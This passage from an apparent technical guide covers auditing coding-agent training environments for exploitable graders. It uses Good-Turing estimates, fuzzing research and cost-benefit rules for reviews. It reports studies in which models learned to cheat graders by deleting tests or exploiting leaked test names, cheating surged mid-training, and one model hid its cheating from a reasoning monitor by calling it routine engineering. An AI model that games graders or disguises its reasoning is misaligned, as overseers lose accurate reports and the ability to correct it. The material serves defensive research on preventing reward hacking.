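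The Good-Turing estimate works because a kind that appears once would have been new if that observation had come last. If a kind has probability *p*, the chance of seeing it exactly once in *n* observations is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing by *n* gives *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that the first *n* observations miss it and the next one shows it is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is almost the same when *p* is small. Summed over all kinds, the first expression gives the average value of the estimate, and the second gives the chance that the next observation is a new kind. The first sum is slightly larger, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

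Four singletons are little to go on, though. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee, due to McAllester and Ortiz, that the error is at most

1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / *n*)

with probability at least 1 − γ. For 400 rollouts and 95 percent confidence, this is 26 percentage points. The typical error is probably much smaller, but guaranteeing an error below 1 point with this formula would take about 257,000 rollouts.

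Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, get tighter limits on the chance of a new kind of failure by betting on whether the next output will show one. New kinds appear so often early on that they would ruin any bet started then, so the method spreads its stake over bets that start at different times. The method relies on this chance never rising as the list of known kinds grows. They write that the problem would be hopeless if the chance could change arbitrarily.

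The test of the method used records of real coding-agent sessions, which an AI judge had sorted into 538 kinds of failure. Showing that the chance of a new kind was below 10 percent took an average of 3,045 correctly labelled sessions. Combining a cheap automatic judge with random checks reduced the number of checked labels to 896 but required running 8,943 sessions. Even 896 checked labels is more than twice the developer's whole budget. Broader kinds would make the target easier to reach, but a limit on the chance of a new kind would then be less informative. The developer should define the kinds before counting them.

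### What fuzzing adds

A *fuzzer* tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. To decide when to stop, Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treated each path through a program as a species and used the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path. If the fuzzer has found no bug, that chance is an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals one. In tests on six programs, totalling 8.2 months of fuzzing, the estimates had fairly low bias and high precision. But fuzzers can run thousands of inputs a second, so they produce far more data than human reviewers can.

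Later work found that the estimate can be too high or too low. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show that it can be far too high when one input reveals many new things at once. In their example, the hundredth input reaches a new part of the program and raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021. The formula then gives a probability of 10.21, which is impossible. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain at least one singleton, which gives 3/100. In their tests, stopping by the standard estimate wasted seven times as much testing time as stopping by theirs. Reviewers should likewise count a rollout only once, even if it reveals three new kinds of flaw.

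Underestimating the remaining risk matters more for training than overestimating it. Many fuzzers generate new inputs from those that worked before, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk in this case. A tester might have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer than the estimate suggests.

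### How many flaws remain, and how often they matter

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, argue that a software company deciding whether to release a product should care more about how likely users are to encounter a defect than about how many remain. Ten defects behind an obscure menu affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. The paper therefore applies the Good-Turing formula to reports from test users. Böhme's samples come from a fuzzer, so they reflect how often a machine triggers each bug rather than how often people do.

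In their simulation with 20 equally common defects, the average estimate after 50 encounters was 8.1 percent, slightly above the true 7.7 percent, but only 57 percent of individual estimates were at least as high as the true value. The estimate is an upper bound only on average, so a developer with a single sample can't rely on it as one.

The argument applies to training because the model learns from rollouts, not from a list of tasks. Ninety flawed tasks whose flaws the model never triggers may do less harm than three tasks on which it is constantly rewarded for deleting tests. A sample of rewarded rollouts estimates how often the model is rewarded for exploiting flaws, while an elusion sample estimates the number of flawed tasks. The developer needs both because the elusion sample also counts flaws that the model doesn't exploit now but may exploit later.

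Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also describe their estimate as a snapshot of the software's current state. Fixing one bug may change that state by letting users reach other bugs that it had blocked. An estimate for a grader can likewise become outdated after a repair if the model can switch to another loophole, as attackers did with fake packages and fake processes. The developer should therefore draw new rollouts after a major repair.

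### When training makes a rare exploit common

Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of using a certain exploit on any rollout. A sample of 400 rollouts has a 67 percent chance of missing it. But if each training step uses 256 rollouts, the exploit has a 92 percent chance of appearing within ten steps. If a rollout that uses the exploit is the only success in a group of 16, its advantage is +3.87, and training makes the exploit more likely.

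The research group EleutherAI measured such a rise on programming tasks with known loopholes. At the first checkpoint, the model produced two successful exploits in about 10,000 attempts, each of a different kind, so the Good-Turing estimate would have been about 0.02 percent. By the last checkpoint, the overall exploit rate was 61 percent. Four kinds of exploit that had not appeared before checkpoint 25 reached a combined rate of 44 percent on their tasks. EleutherAI had trained the model directly on examples of other exploits, so reinforcement learning may produce a different pattern.

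EleutherAI also tried to estimate early how often rare exploits occur, by starting the model's reasoning with text that led towards them. At the first three checkpoints tested, the estimates were between about 600 and 100,000 times too low. The trend in the estimates distinguished exploits that later became common from those that did not, but mostly by distinguishing a model trained to exploit from models that were not.

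Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) found in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* that cheating rose suddenly during reinforcement learning. They showed a small model 3,000 examples of cheating and 8,000 honest ones, then trained it on 256 coding tasks with exploitable graders. Cheating stayed rare for about 50 steps and then surged, passing their threshold for a sustained outbreak at step 72. In the last ten of 160 steps, the model cheated in 66 percent of rollouts. A developer who had sampled rollouts at step 40 would have seen little cause for concern.

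A Good-Turing estimate or a betting limit applies only to the checkpoint that produced the rollouts. The developer can recompute either one at later checkpoints but can't use the result to predict what the model will do after more training.

### Comparing the next review with its cost

The priority score ranks tasks by the harm a review is expected to avert per hour. To decide when to stop, the developer compares the best review still available with its cost and continues only if

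chance of finding a flaw × chance of repair × harm averted > cost of the review

A developer can always drop a flawed task, so the chance of repair can be set to 1 if the harm includes the cost of losing the task. At $150 per review and a 2 percent chance of finding a flaw, the next random review is worth its cost only if finding a flaw averts at least $7,500 of harm. Even an expensive false fail rarely costs that much. For example, losing a $2,000 task and wasting $2,400 of compute on it costs $4,400. If the next task is a relative of a flawed one and has a 36 percent chance of a flaw, the break-even harm is only about $420. The developer should therefore stop reviewing random tasks for false fails well before it stops reviewing relatives. Fixing a flaw in shared grader code averts harm in every task that uses the code, which can justify many more reviews.

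False passes are harder to price. Suppose one in ten of the flaws would teach the model to cheat, and the developer would pay $50,000 to prevent one such flaw. A random review is then worth about $179 ($100 for those flaws and $79 for the rest), which is more than the $150 it costs. If the developer would pay only $30,000, the total falls to $139 and the developer should stop reviewing. Because the price is uncertain, the developer should repeat the calculation with several values.

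A review can also be worthwhile because it might change a decision. If the developer would postpone training at a flaw rate of 4 percent, the elusion sample of 150 is too small to rule out that rate, because its interval reaches 5.7 percent.

This rule fails for extremely rare flaws that could do extreme harm. Li and colleagues point out that no sample can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to detect can cause unlimited damage. For such flaws, the developer has to restrict what the model can do in the task setting, whatever the sample shows.

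### Repairing, dropping or watching instead

When another review isn't worth its cost, the developer can still reduce the harm from flaws it has not found. Lu and colleagues compared several ways to do so, using the same automatic detector for the four that respond to flagged rollouts. The last column shows the share of 120 other coding tasks that the trained model could genuinely solve in at least one of eight attempts:

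| Response | Average cheating during training | Other tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Drop every task with a flagged rollout | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Give flagged rollouts no reward | 0.1% | 38.3% |
| Leave flagged rollouts out of training | 0.2% | 40.0% |
| Repair before training, one task at a time | 37.2% | 20.8% |
| Repair before training, copied to similar tasks | 0.05% | 41.7% |
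| Repair during training, copied to similar tasks | 0.06% | 46.7% |

The intervals for the last column extend about 7 to 9 points either way, so the order of the top four responses is less certain than their lead over the others. The tasks in each of the eight families were built to share a weakness, which favours copying repairs.

Dropping tasks did badly because it removed 251 of the 256 by step 55. If a detector wrongly flags 2 percent of correct rollouts, a task with 16 correct rollouts has a 28 percent chance of removal each time the model attempts it. Dropping a family after a person has confirmed its flaw is much safer, and losing ten tasks out of 5,000 is a small loss. The developer could also lower a suspect family's weight so the model attempts its tasks less often. This delays the discovery of an exploit but doesn't prevent it, and Lu and colleagues did not test lowering weights.

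Watching the training run can catch exploits that no earlier review could have found. Reflection had AI judges look for nearly identical patches that received different grades, and investigate tasks on which every rollout failed. *Avalon-M1*'s developers audited their training environments before launch, but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. One environment had been giving the model the names of hidden tests.

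The developer's response to an alarm also matters. When Lu and colleagues withheld reward based on a monitor that read the model's reasoning, the model learned to describe its cheating as routine engineering. It still cheated in 68 percent of rollouts in the last ten steps. Repairing the grader does not create this incentive for the model to disguise what it does.

### When to reopen a closed audit

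An audit describes particular graders, a particular model and the exploits known at the time. The developer should reopen it when any of these changes:

| Change | Results that no longer hold | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a grader | Verdicts on every task that uses it | Rerun stored correct solutions and counterexamples, then review a sample of its tasks |
| A stronger model begins training | Failed attacks and estimates from the old model's rollouts | Repeat the attacks and sample new rewarded rollouts |
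| A new kind of exploit appears | Clean verdicts from reviewers who did not know about it | Write a rule for it and search every task |

A stronger model can exploit flaws that an earlier review missed. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, their repair system found nothing to fix before training in two of the eight families, 64 tasks in all. It repaired those tasks only when it ran during training and the improving model had begun to exploit them. Gulati and Wunder likewise say that a score for choosing what to review needs revalidating after any change to the model, the data or the way the model runs.

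Changing the training method can also make exploits appear earlier. *SimHack* (2026) found that cheating can start earlier when the model makes more attempts at each prompt, because it is more likely to find a rare trick. Training on easy tasks first also led to earlier cheating than many other task orders. After such a change, the developer should start checking rollouts sooner.

If someone edits a grader used in 60 tasks, verdicts on the other 4,940 still stand, so the developer doesn't have to repeat all 400 reviews each time. But reviewers must be available during the training run. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, delaying each repair by 20 steps made little difference, while a delay of 50 steps reduced the share of other tasks solved from 46.7 to 39.2 percent. The developer should therefore keep some of its 400 reviews for the run, when a person may have to confirm a suspected exploit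 within a few dozen steps.
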